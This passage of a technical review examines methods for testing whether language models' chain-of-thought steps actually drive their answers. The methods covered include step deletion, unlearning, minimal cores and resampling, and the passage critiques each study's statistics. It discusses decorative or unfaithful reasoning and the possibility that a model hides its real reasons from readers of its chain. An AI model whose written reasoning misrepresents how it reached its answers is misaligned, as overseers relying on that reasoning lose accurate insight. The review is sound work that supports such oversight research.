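*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), by the same researchers, compares the effect of removing selected text with that of removing random text of the same size. It reports that, across 120 combinations of model, task and measure for chains of thought, many large deletion effects were no larger than random ones. For Qwen-32B on school maths, the raw deletion score was 0.97 out of 1, but removing the selected text had a larger effect than removing random text only 42% of the time. A large deletion effect may just mean that the model handles damaged text badly.

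For closed models, it is also unclear what the steps are. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), whose study includes the newer GPT-6 Astra, notes that companies hide these models' raw reasoning. The sentences that o4-mini or GPT-5.4 writes in reply to a prompt are a visible explanation, which may follow private reasoning that no one outside the company can edit. A reasoning model can also reason privately again before it answers a question about an edited chain. Low necessity then shows that the model can do without a sentence of its explanation, but not how much it depended on its private reasoning.

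A missing explanation also doesn't show that the model didn't reason. In the first version, 62% of GPT-OSS-120B's medical answers had fewer than two steps, and some were just a letter. Basu and Chakraborty take this brevity as a possible sign that the model doesn't need to reason. But Boppana and colleagues studied long chains of thought from the same model, so a one-letter reply could come after one.

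Instructions can also affect the results. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini either inserted errors or deleted a step in the chains of eleven Claude and GPT models on 30 problems. The models had to give one answer that followed the edited reasoning and another worked out from scratch. Saffarini counted 56% of trials as faithful, with 67–69% for the newest models and 35–42% for the smallest. By contrast, Basu and Chakraborty found low necessity for these two families on school maths, with 4.8% for Claude Opus and 8.8% for GPT-5.4, far below the small models' average of 55%. Stronger models may simply be better at following an argument when told to, whether or not they would otherwise rely on it.

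### Single and conflicting cues

Basu and Chakraborty wrote 400 artificial examples to test whether the task itself affects necessity. The examples were of four kinds: reviews with a single telling keyword, reviews with two or three opposing signals, classifications based on three independent features, and sums with three or four chained operations. In three models, necessity rose to between 28% and 35% on the reviews with opposing signals.

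This rise fits the structure of the arguments. With one keyword, most steps will repeat the same point in different words, so deleting one doesn't change the answer. With conflicting cues, some steps support the answer and others oppose it, so deleting one can change the answer. A model that never used its steps should not have shown this rise, because it could still read the review in both cases. The low necessity on ordinary film reviews is therefore partly due to the reviews themselves.

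An alternative explanation is that a model's answers on mixed reviews are less certain, so any edit might change them. Deleting an irrelevant sentence from the same chains would show how many of the changes come from uncertainty alone.

### Testing a step after weakening the others

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that deals with backup more directly. They test each sentence twice, once after the original preceding steps and once after altered ones. The alteration should disable any earlier step that was serving as backup for the sentence. They alter steps by changing their numbers by up to 3, and delete a tested sentence if it has no numbers.

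The chain always stops right after the tested sentence, and a cue makes the model answer at once. Zhao and colleagues then compare the model's confidence in its original answer with the sentence intact and with it altered:

True Thinking Score = ½ × (|effect after intact steps| + |effect after altered steps|)

They measured eleven open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion parameters. On competition maths, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's sentences scored 0.005 or less, a level they call decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 on harder competition problems, the average score was around 0.03, and only 6.4% of sentences scored above 0.3.

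The hexadecimal chain illustrates a strength and a limitation of this method. Suppose the alterations change the numbers of bits in A1, A2 and B2, and change B1 to, say, 419,432, which is still in the range given by B2. As before, the ideal reader chooses at random when two routes disagree.

| Sentence tested | Effect after intact steps | Effect after altered steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
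| A2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting B2 from the full chain has no effect, but this measure scores it as high as A2. Half of that score is a real improvement, because it comes from testing B2 when the altered steps have spoiled route A. The other half appears only because the altered B2 points to a wrong answer. A1 and B1 still score zero, because the chain stops before their linked partners appear. The measure therefore counts half of the chain as decorative, even though A1 and B1 each belong to a complete route. Altering the context also spoils a sentence's own premises along with the competing steps. B2 avoids this problem only because a small change to 419,430 happens not to matter.

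Using false numbers is itself a weakness. Nikankin and colleagues removed steps rather than replacing them because a replacement has its own side effects, which are hard to separate from the effect of losing the original step.

Removing many steps at once gives stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains, and its accuracy fell little. It fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps instead. If the low-scoring steps had mattered only as backups for each other, deleting them together should have lowered accuracy. The deleted steps could still be backups for the steps that remained. Later steps also tended to score higher, so the shortened chains may often have kept a statement of the answer.

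Training a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains reduced its average reasoning on competition maths from 732 tokens to 488 and left accuracy unchanged at 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the drop is 33%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the score corresponds to something in the models' internal activity. They took the average difference in activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it while a model read an altered step that it had previously ignored. At the most responsive layer, this changed a distilled Qwen model's answer from right to wrong in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model, at 18%. The score seems to track something about whether a model uses a step, at least in some models. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe that may miss some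 causal pathways.

### Removing a step's content from the weights

Deletion removes a sentence from the text, but the knowledge behind it stays in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the knowledge as well.

They had a model write a chain of thought and then, for each sentence in the chain, trained a separate copy of the model to be less likely to produce that sentence's content words. Each copy then answered the question without writing a chain. If the answer changed, they took this as evidence that the original answer had relied on the knowledge in that sentence. They used only questions that the original model answered the same way with and without a chain.

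The experiment covered four models with up to 8 billion parameters and about 230 questions from each of four sets, on school science, sports and general knowledge. Unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and the questions. The models kept between 95% and 99.5% of their answers to 20 other questions from the same set, and their scores on a general exam benchmark changed by at most 0.3 points.

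Unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer to 22–71% of questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed more answers than putting a mistake into one step of the written chain. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests that edit the text may underestimate faithfulness, because a model can recover the removed information from its weights.

The figures for whole questions are inflated, though, because a chain has about eight sentences and so about eight chances to change the answer. If each round of unlearning independently altered 3% of unrelated answers, eight rounds would alter 22% of them at least once. The results for single sentences are a fairer comparison. Unlearning one sentence changed the answer in 8–32% of cases, but changed only 0.5–5% of unrelated answers, so the content of the sentence does appear to matter.

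Tutek and colleagues also found that the more thoroughly they unlearned a sentence, the more often the answer changed, with a correlation above 0.9. General damage to the model could explain part of this. At the strongest setting for Llama-3-8B on one set of questions, unlearning changed 97% of the answers it was meant to affect, but also about 40% of the unrelated ones.

Fifteen graduate students rated how well 100 sentences supported the model's answer, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effects of unlearning. So a sentence can look like a strong premise but have little to do with how the model gets its answer.

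The altered models answer without a chain, so the test measures whether the answer depends on the knowledge the written steps express, not whether the model uses the steps themselves. It also suits facts better than calculations, which Tutek and colleagues avoided because arithmetic is harder to unlearn. Zaman and Srivastava later reused the test but could apply it to only some of their questions.

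Unlearning doesn't eliminate every kind of backup either. It can stop a model from restoring a missing premise, but not from reaching the same answer by a different route. If Tom's club and his being a lifeguard each imply that he can swim, a model that has unlearned the fact about the club will still answer correctly. Tutek and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness.

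## Finding the smallest set of steps that keeps the answer

Tests that remove one step at a time all have trouble with backup, where other steps make up for the one removed. An alternative is to keep deleting steps as long as the model still gives its original answer, then examine the steps that remain. A minimal core is a smallest set of steps that preserves that answer.

Finding one with certainty takes an enormous number of checks. An experimenter can either keep or delete each step, so a chain of T steps has 2^T possible subsets, or 1,024 for just ten steps. Researchers therefore use a shortcut called greedy backward elimination:

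1. Start with the whole chain.
2. Try deleting each remaining step by itself, and check whether the model still gives its original answer.
3. Among the deletions that keep the answer, make the one that does the least harm, such as the one that lowers the model's confidence least.
4. Repeat from 2 until every possible deletion changes the answer.

Ten steps need at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 checks, and fifty need at most 1,275. The remaining set is irreducible, meaning that removing any single step changes the answer, because otherwise the search would have continued. But it may not be the smallest such set, because the search never puts a step back.

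In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha give an example that asks for the sum of the squares of two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The chain first uses the identity (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² to get 100 − 42 = 58 in three steps. It then works out that the numbers are 3 and 7 and checks that 9 + 49 = 58, in two steps. The core they show is the three-step route. For a reader who needs one complete route, both routes are irreducible, but only the two-step route is a minimal core. A search that deletes either step of that route can no longer find it.

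### Short chains from four models

Chowdhury and Manocha extracted cores from chains written by GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and two distilled R1 models. The questions came from six benchmarks covering school maths, competition maths, graduate-level science and yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The chains were short, averaging ten steps. The search removed 46% of the steps on average, and the model kept its answer in 86% of cases. The share removed ranged from 34% for the smallest model on hard competition problems to 61% for GPT-5 on school maths.

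The 86% is odd. The search accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same, so every core should keep the answer. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but perhaps some deletions passed the check by luck and failed when the model answered again.

The cores are also puzzlingly large. GPT-5's cores on school maths averaged 3.8 steps, and if they were irreducible, deleting any one step would have changed its answer. Yet GPT-5 can presumably solve nearly all such problems from the question alone, so their minimal cores would be empty. In the example about squares, the last step of the core already states that the answer is 58, so it is hard to see why a model would need the two steps before it. Results for the question without any steps would help to explain this, but the paper doesn't report them.

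When Chowdhury and Manocha deleted about 40% of the steps, the greedy search kept the answer 84% of the time, compared with 57% for random deletion. The greedy search has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses its deletions by checking the answer. A third method, which measured each step's necessity once and then deleted the least necessary steps first, kept the answer 77% of the time. Backup may explain part of the gap between 77% and 84%. When one of two interchangeable steps is deleted, the other becomes necessary, and a ranking made at the start doesn't account for this.

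The cores also depend on what counts as a step, as Vorobej admitted about his own test for arguments. They contained 49% of the steps when each step was a sentence, but 67% when each was a paragraph. They also grew to 61–66% of the steps when the shortened chain had to preserve the probabilities of the possible answers, not just the answer.

Chowdhury and Manocha also find that the top three steps hold 65% of the measured necessity. To calculate this, they delete each step alone, measure how much less probable the original answer becomes, count any negative effects as zero and divide each effect by the total. The resulting shares don't show how large the total is, and it may be tiny. Noise alone can also produce concentrated shares. If deleting each of ten steps had only a random effect, normally distributed around zero, the top three would still hold about 80% of the total, because about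 half the effects would count as zero. Chowdhury and Manocha also acknowledge that steps that can replace each other may all get low scores. So the 65% is weak evidence that the answer depends on three steps.

### Giving a core to another model

Chowdhury and Manocha also gave each model's cores to other models. Those models gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% when they had the full chain and 64% when they had a random selection of steps of the same length. The researchers describe the cores as transferable support for the answer.

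This shows that a core contains information other models can use, but not that the model that wrote the chain used it. Suppose a model works out the length of the hexadecimal number from route A, and a greedy search happens to keep route B. Other models would still answer 19 from route B, so the core would transfer perfectly even though the first model used none of it.

The detailed results are consistent with this. Cores extracted from the chains of Mixtral, an open-weight model, kept the answer 89% of the time when Mixtral read them and 91% when a GPT model did. The GPT model also scored highest on cores from Llama and tied with Qwen for the highest score on cores from Qwen. A strong reader can fill gaps or solve the problem itself, and again there is no baseline in which the reader sees only the question.

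The cores' transfer to other models is evidence against the possibility that the model encoded its real reasons in wording only it could interpret. If it had, other models should have done much worse with its cores.

### Chains that the model needs

Nikankin and colleagues avoided empty cores by keeping only questions that the model usually gets wrong without a chain. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo 3 7B and three distilled R1 models on two collections of maths problems, HARP and MATH-500. The chains were much longer, averaging 68 to 191 sentences depending on the model and collection.

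Before searching for a core, they removed "shortcut steps", meaning any step that states the answer or is enough by itself for the model to get it right at least four times out of five. Otherwise the search could end with a single sentence such as "So the answer is −21." They then dropped any chain that no longer led to the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on HARP, this left 938 of 2,808 chains. A final calculation that contains the result can also count as a shortcut, so the remaining chains may be mostly those where the model can do that calculation without writing it down.

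A shortened chain also has to be reasonably natural for the model to have written. Nikankin and colleagues call this attainability and measure it with perplexity, which is higher the more a text surprises the model:

attainability = 1 − (perplexity of shortened chain − perplexity of full chain) / (perplexity of immediate answer − perplexity of full chain)

If the perplexity is 2 for the full chain, 12 for giving the answer immediately and 4 for the shortened chain, attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8. Attainability and sufficiency must each be at least 0.8, so the shortened chain just meets the attainability threshold.

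Next, they found the shortest opening part of the chain that met both conditions. This sufficient prefix contained between 34% and 64% of the steps on average. They then deleted steps from the prefix in three orders. The first was based on the model's internal computations, using gradients to estimate how strongly each step influenced later ones. The second came from a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the steps and ranked them by importance. The third was random. The first two methods also discarded some steps at the start. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the prefix.

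| Model | HARP, gradients | HARP, random | HARP, judge | MATH-500, gradients | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1, distilled, 1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1, distilled, 7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1, distilled, 14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

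The gradient method found the smallest cores in nine of the ten comparisons, but usually beat random deletion by only two to four percentage points. Deleting steps in the judge's order left the largest cores every time. The example about squares suggests a possible reason. A judge would probably call the final check redundant and delete it first, which leaves the longer route. Random deletion will sometimes remove a step from the longer route first and leave the shorter one.

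These differences confirm that greedy deletion often misses the smallest core. Some of the cores may also be too small, because five answers are a noisy test. A set of steps that leads to the right answer only 60% of the time will pass about a third of the checks (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.34). Because the search runs many checks and retries failed deletions, it has many chances to accept a set that passes by luck.

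### Routes outside the prefix

A sufficient prefix ends at the first step where the steps so far are enough to give the answer. If the hexadecimal chain gives route A first, the prefix contains only A1 and A2, so route B is excluded before the search for a core begins.

Even if the routes are mixed together, the prefix can't contain two entirely separate ones. Without its last step, the prefix isn't enough to keep the answer, so every complete route in it must include that step. This assumes that extra steps never stop a model from using a route it already has, which is only roughly true of real models. Removing shortcut steps has a similar effect, because a step that is enough by itself is a one-step route.

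Nikankin and colleagues chose the prefix partly to avoid "multiple redundant sufficient subsequences", which makes sense for studying one path to the answer. However, this means we can't use their results to estimate how often a whole chain contains convergent routes. Only overlapping routes can remain in the prefix, such as the arguments that Fred is male because he is an uncle or because he is a father, which share a conditional premise.

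Such overlaps may be common. When two searches of the same prefix end with cores of different sizes, they have found different sets of steps. Noisy checks will explain some of the differences, but the gap between 27% and 41% for the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on HARP is large. The paper doesn't report how many steps the different cores had in common.

### Predicting which steps matter

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether a step's importance can be predicted from the model's internal activity at that step. They trained probes to distinguish steps in the gradient method's core, which they labelled important, from steps the method discarded at the outset, which they labelled removable. The probes were right 80–84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the same steps by reading them, was right at most 60% of the time, even with the whole text. The activity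 at a step can't reflect later text, so the signal exists before the model writes the steps that depend on that step.

But the judge was asked whether later sentences would lose their logical support if a step were removed, while the labels record whether the model could still find the answer. A step can be a premise for later ones and still be removable because the model can work it out again. For example, one removable step correctly adds up the numbers from 0 to 26, while one of the steps in a core consists only of "sqrt(3481) =?" If several routes lead to the answer, the labels also depend on which one the search kept, and the text may not show which one that was.

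The probes had advantages over the judge too. They had training examples, whereas the judge had none, and they didn't have to classify the 40–53% of prefix steps that fell between the two categories. Their reported accuracy is the best reached at any point in training, so it is somewhat inflated.

Since the labels came from gradients, the probes might only have learned to predict the gradient method's output. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from random deletion, which were still right 75–83% of the time. This also suggests that the cores aren't arbitrary, because no probe could predict which steps would survive a random order of deletion if every order led to a completely different core.

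Probes did about as well using the activity of a second model reading the chain as using the activity of the model that wrote it. So a step's importance, like the cores in the transfer experiment, may depend more on what a capable reader can get from the text than on how the original model reached its answer.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes can also predict importance as measured by resampling, which normally takes hundreds of continuations per prompt. The paper argues that this makes the measure more likely to reflect the model's computation than a quirk of the procedure. However, a probe could also predict a quirk, for example by detecting length if the procedure gave long steps higher scores. Nikankin and colleagues tested for this in their own data and found that length, position and other surface features together predicted importance much less well than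 the probes did.

### Pruning and lost backup

If pruning a chain removes steps that were backups for others, some of the remaining steps should become more necessary. A small experiment in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) seems to show this, but there are other explanations for the result.

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* provides a score for deciding which steps to prune. Starting from a chain with a correct answer, an experimenter replaces one step with an incompatible one and has the model regenerate the rest several times. The step's score is the share of these continuations that end in a wrong answer, so a step scores 0.7 if seven out of ten do. Pruning removes the steps with low scores. In ten questions, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.88 after pruning.

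The average necessity score could rise after pruning simply because the low-scoring steps are gone. If six steps score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is 0.4. Removing the first four raises it to 0.9, although neither remaining step has become more necessary.

Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.60 before pruning and from 0.67 to 1.00 afterwards. If these are scores for single steps, selection can't fully explain the increase, because every remaining step scored higher than any step did before pruning. But selection could explain all of it if the scores are averages for whole questions. The paper presents them by question but also calls them values of reasoning steps, so it isn't clear which they are.

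Lost backup can raise a step's score only if pruning removed something before that step. The model rewrites everything after the replaced step, so the original later steps can't act as backup even in the full chain.

A third explanation is possible because the test replaces a step with a false or incompatible one instead of deleting it. A pruned chain has fewer correct steps to contradict the replacement, so the model may be more likely to follow the error. This fits Von Recum and colleagues' finding that early errors do more harm than late ones. Chen and colleagues could separate the explanations by comparing each remaining step's score before and after pruning, then repeating the comparison with steps deleted instead of replaced.

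*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found the same rise in samples of 15 problems, but it too compares averages. Its pruning results suggest that a larger share of the steps is unnecessary on easy problems. In one setting, pruning shortened DeepSeek-V3's chains from 5.4 steps to 1.3 on school maths, but only from 120 to 97 on hard competition problems.

### Looking for a second core

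Single-step deletions can reveal that a chain has more than one irreducible core. Suppose again that extra steps never stop a model from using a route it already has. A step is then necessary in the full chain only if every core contains it, because the model keeps its answer after a deletion exactly when at least one core is left intact. So if a model needs its chain but no single deletion changes the answer, the chain must have at least two cores, with no step common to all of them.

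The single-step tests by Nikankin and colleagues nearly fit this pattern, since the vast majority had no meaningful effect. The researchers deleted a step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced the model's internal activity at that step with an average from other contexts. Paraphrasing kept the meaning, so its lack of effect is unsurprising, but the deletions suggest that most of the chains had several cores. Some of these cores may be trivial, such as a closing sentence that repeats the result.

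After finding one core, the experimenter can run one more check by deleting all of it and testing the remaining steps. If the model still gives its original answer, and couldn't do so from the question alone, the chain contains a second core that shares no steps with the first, and so has convergent routes for that reader. If the answer changes, there may still be another core that overlaps with the first. Repeating the search with different deletion orders could find it, and would also show which steps keep reappearing.

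A greedy search returns one core even if the chain contains several, so finding one is not evidence that there are no others. Finding several would show that the model can reach the answer in more than one way when it reads an edited chain, but it would not show which way the model used when it first answered.

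## Replacing a step and letting the model continue

A minimal core shows what a reader can get from a finished chain, but the model that wrote the chain had only the text so far at each step. Resampling recreates that situation by having the model rewrite a step and continue from there. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled one sentence at a time to look for sentences with an outsized effect on the rest of the chain.

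### Counterfactual importance

To test a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues have the model continue 100 times from the text that ends with S. They also have it continue 100 times from the text that ends just before S, so that it writes some sentence T in that place. Each continuation, or rollout, runs to a final answer. The importance of S is the distance between the two resulting distributions of answers:

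importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer without S, given that T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer with S) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability without S times the logarithm of that probability divided by the probability with S. Suppose 80% of rollouts with S end in 19, only 40% do without it, and all the others end in 20. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. It would also be 0.38 if S had reduced the share of 19s from 60% to 20%, because the measure doesn't show which answer a sentence favours.

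The condition on T is needed because the model often writes S again in slightly different words, and such a rollout can't be used to learn what happens without S. Bogdan and colleagues use a small model to convert sentences into vectors, and count two sentences as different if the similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. That threshold is the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different, whatever they mean.

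If the model nearly always repeats a sentence, few rollouts pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten rollouts are unreliable. Apart from sampling noise, leaving out the filter should underestimate the importance of such sentences, because rollouts that repeat the sentence make the two distributions more alike. Bogdan and colleagues suggest instead that leaving it out could overestimate their importance.

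In the first version of the paper, Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 chains that a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters wrote for 10 competition maths problems, one correct and one incorrect chain per problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in a typical chain at 100 rollouts each would take about 14,400 rollouts. They chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. These choices make important sentences easier to find. On a problem that the model always solves, every sentence would score close to zero.

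### Why plans score higher than calculations

GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. Calculations were the most common, at 33%, followed by recalled facts at 20%, plans at 16% and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, at 14%.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured importance by forced answering, which compares the answers the model gives when made to stop reasoning before and after each sentence. Calculations had the largest effect on that measure. With resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered most, and calculations and recalled facts less. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

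The two methods disagree because only resampling lets the model keep reasoning after the sentence. Suppose a model decides to convert a hexadecimal number to decimal, then does the arithmetic. If it has to answer straight after the decision, it doesn't have the decimal number yet, so the decision seems useless and only the later arithmetic seems to matter. If the model can continue, most rollouts after the decision do the arithmetic and reach the answer. Resampling in the middle of the arithmetic then has little effect, because the model redoes the same calculation. Resampling therefore shows when the model became likely to reach the answer, even if the text didn't yet contain enough to answer immediately.

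The filter may exaggerate this contrast. The most damaging alternative to a correct calculation is the same calculation with a wrong result, such as "6 × 16 = 86" instead of "6 × 16 = 96". The two differ by one digit, so the filter would probably treat them as having the same meaning and discard the rollout. Bogdan and colleagues report that resampled calculations counted as different from the original less often than resampled plans did. That could mean the model reliably repeats its calculations, or that the filter misses changed digits.

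### Links between sentences

Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a sentence similar in meaning to the later one appears in rollouts with and without the earlier one. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. A later remark that the difference seemed large made each of five subsequent checks 25 to 32 points more likely, but adding up the 4s made one later recheck 22 points less likely.

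These figures are total effects. If a plan influences a final check only through the calculations in between, resampling still shows a link from the plan to the check. To isolate direct links, Bogdan and colleagues use attention suppression. They keep the original text but block all later tokens from attending to one sentence, then measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. A large change suggests that the model used the blocked sentence at that point.

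The method puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, so Bogdan and colleagues checked its results against resampling. The two methods' estimates of the links between sentences had an average rank correlation of 0.20, and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. For sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total, it was 0.34. They call these correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But a correlation of 0.20 leaves most of the differences unexplained, and part of the correlation may come from distance alone if neighbouring sentences affect each other more on both measures.

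Attention weights give a hint about which sentences matter, and measuring them takes less compute than resampling. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own weighting of earlier positions. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues call these "receiver heads". These heads tended to focus on plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. The attention a sentence received from them correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences under resampling.

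The model's accuracy on a separate set of problems was 64%. It fell to 28% when Bogdan and colleagues disabled the 512 heads, out of 1,920, whose attention was most concentrated, and to 37% when they disabled 512 other heads, mostly chosen at random from the same layers. When they disabled 256 heads instead, accuracy was 49% and 53%, respectively, too close to distinguish. Receiver heads may matter more than others, but looking at which steps they attend to is a poor substitute for an intervention.

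### From 20 bits to 19

Bogdan and colleagues applied all three methods to a real chain about how many bits the hexadecimal number 66666 needs, the same question as in the constructed chain with two routes to 19. The model first multiplies five hexadecimal digits by four bits each and gets 20. This is one too many, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits.

In sentence 12, the model proposes to convert the number or check for a leading zero, which would address the problem. But the success rate of its rollouts, which has been falling since sentence 6, rises sharply only at sentence 13, where the model suggests calculating the number's decimal value. Forced answering doesn't show this rise, because sentence 13 contains no result that the model could use if it had to answer immediately.

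The paper gives five other sentences that the model wrote at this position, and they show why it mattered. Two led to the correct answer, including one that proposed converting the number to decimal first, which is nearly the same plan. One of the three that failed started by writing the first digit as 0110, which resembles the first step of the constructed chain's shorter route but keeps the misleading zero.

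After sentence 13, the chain continues as follows:

- **Sentences 14–33:** The model expands the number in powers of 16 and adds up the terms to get 419,430.
- **Sentences 34–41:** It places this number between 2^18 and 2^19, so the answer is 19 bits.
- **Sentences 42–45:** It notices the conflict with its earlier answer of 20.
- **Sentences 46–63:** It repeats the conversion and gets 19 again.
- **Sentences 64–66:** It returns to the conflict and suggests that leading zeros don't count.

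Attention suppression showed links consistent with this account. The decision to check the first answer (12) affected the statement of the new answer (43) and the explanation of the mistake (66). The decimal result (32) affected both the decision to recheck it (46) and the conclusion that it was correct (59).

The model returns to 20 bits in sentence 68, even though Bogdan and colleagues treat sentence 66 as the resolution. In sentence 71 it writes "So, which is correct?" and then repeats the explanation about leading zeros. Sentence 73 is the first after which every rollout reached the right answer.

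The decimal calculation first appears as an objection to the digit count. Once the model subtracts the leading zero, the digit count also gives 19, and the two calculations agree. Sentences 50–58 repeat the arithmetic of the earlier decimal conversion almost line by line, so deleting one of the original sums would leave a copy. The repetition also complicates attention suppression. Blocking sentence 32 hides one statement of 419,430, but the number also appears in sentences 33, 35 and 39, so a weak link from sentence 32 wouldn't show that the model didn't use the number.

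### Importance as advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure that shows direction as well as size. It comes from reinforcement learning, where the advantage of an action is how much better one can expect to do after taking it than on average. Here the action is a reasoning step. V is the probability of reaching the chain's original answer from the text before the step, and Q is the same probability once the step has been added:

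advantage = Q − V

If 60% of rollouts give the original answer before a step and 75% do after it, the step's advantage is 0.15. A second version counts rollouts that give the correct answer instead of the original one, to measure whether a step makes the model more likely to be right.

Du and colleagues estimate these probabilities from 50 rollouts at each step, with steps divided at blank lines. They calculate that comparing two sets of 50 rollouts can reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take nearly 400 rollouts at each step. By the same formula, 100 rollouts can detect a change of about 20 points, so smaller effects of single sentences in the first study may be unreliable. The averages for each type of sentence are more reliable because they combine many sentences.

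Du and colleagues get around this by assuming that the probability mostly stays level and occasionally jumps. A changepoint-detection algorithm finds the jumps and pools all the rollouts from each level stretch. A stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect much smaller changes. They call a step consequential if the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points and they can locate it at that one step.

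Du and colleagues tested this by splitting the rollouts in half. Between 97% and 99% of the consequential steps found in one half met the same criterion in the other. When they compared each step only with the next, 10–36% of the selected steps did. The method's main weakness is that it can attribute a gradual change to a single step. It did this 81% of the time in simulations where the probability rose evenly over five steps. They estimate that 4–13% of real chains, depending on the model, contain such a gradual rise toward the original answer.

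Most steps had no detectable effect. For Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, about 1.8% of steps were consequential, and the share was lower with thinking on. Chains on hard competition problems almost always had at least one consequential step, while chains on school maths were less likely to have one.

In one chain of thought on a geometry problem, two steps raised the possibility of an error. The first concerned the problem setup, and the probability of the model's eventual answer didn't change. The second concerned the coordinates of point A, where the model found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues say that the two steps look equally important from the text alone. This slightly understates what a reader can tell, because the second step names a specific place to look, though nothing in it shows that the suspicion was right.

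These results only partly match the earlier findings on which types of step matter. In correct chains, expressions of uncertainty were again among the steps most likely to be consequential, but with thinking on, so were calculations. The filter may explain the difference, because advantage counts rollouts in which a sum comes out differently. The model's size may also contribute, since a 1.7-billion-parameter model probably makes more arithmetic mistakes than a 14-billion-parameter one, so a correct sum makes more difference.

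### A high chance from the first step

Du and colleagues also tracked how the chance of a correct answer changed over each chain. They call the chance high at a step if it is confidently above 50%, which takes at least 32 correct answers in 50 rollouts. The chance was high at every step in 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's chains with thinking off and 61% with thinking on. Across three models with thinking off, the share was 25% for the smallest and 39% for the largest.

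They excluded the longest 19% of thinking chains because of cost, and these were probably on the harder problems. The exclusion can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the excluded chains had a high chance throughout, about 49% of all chains with thinking on would still have had one.

They conclude that thinking and scale help because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The numbers don't support this, because a rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning that follows. A model that needs 300 steps to solve a problem but reliably writes them has a high chance of success from the start, before it has solved anything. The rise from 24% to 61% may mostly show that thinking makes the model reliable on more problems. Forcing an answer at the first step would show how many problems the model could already solve at that point.

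The cause of a high starting chance is clearer in another of their experiments. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Adding to the prompt that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong raised the share of "not in the wrong" answers from 37% to 95%, and lowered the share of chains with a consequential step from 58% to 15%. Every rollout starts from the same prompt, so the expert's opinion influences the model before the first step and throughout the chain, whatever steps follow. A later sentence that mentions the expert may therefore have no advantage, even though the opinion itself had a large effect.

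### Judging importance from the text

In a summary of the first study, Bogdan and Macar say that people who read a chain to find its important sentences will often miss the most important ones. Their example is sentence 13, which is easy to miss because it contains no result and reads like an aside.

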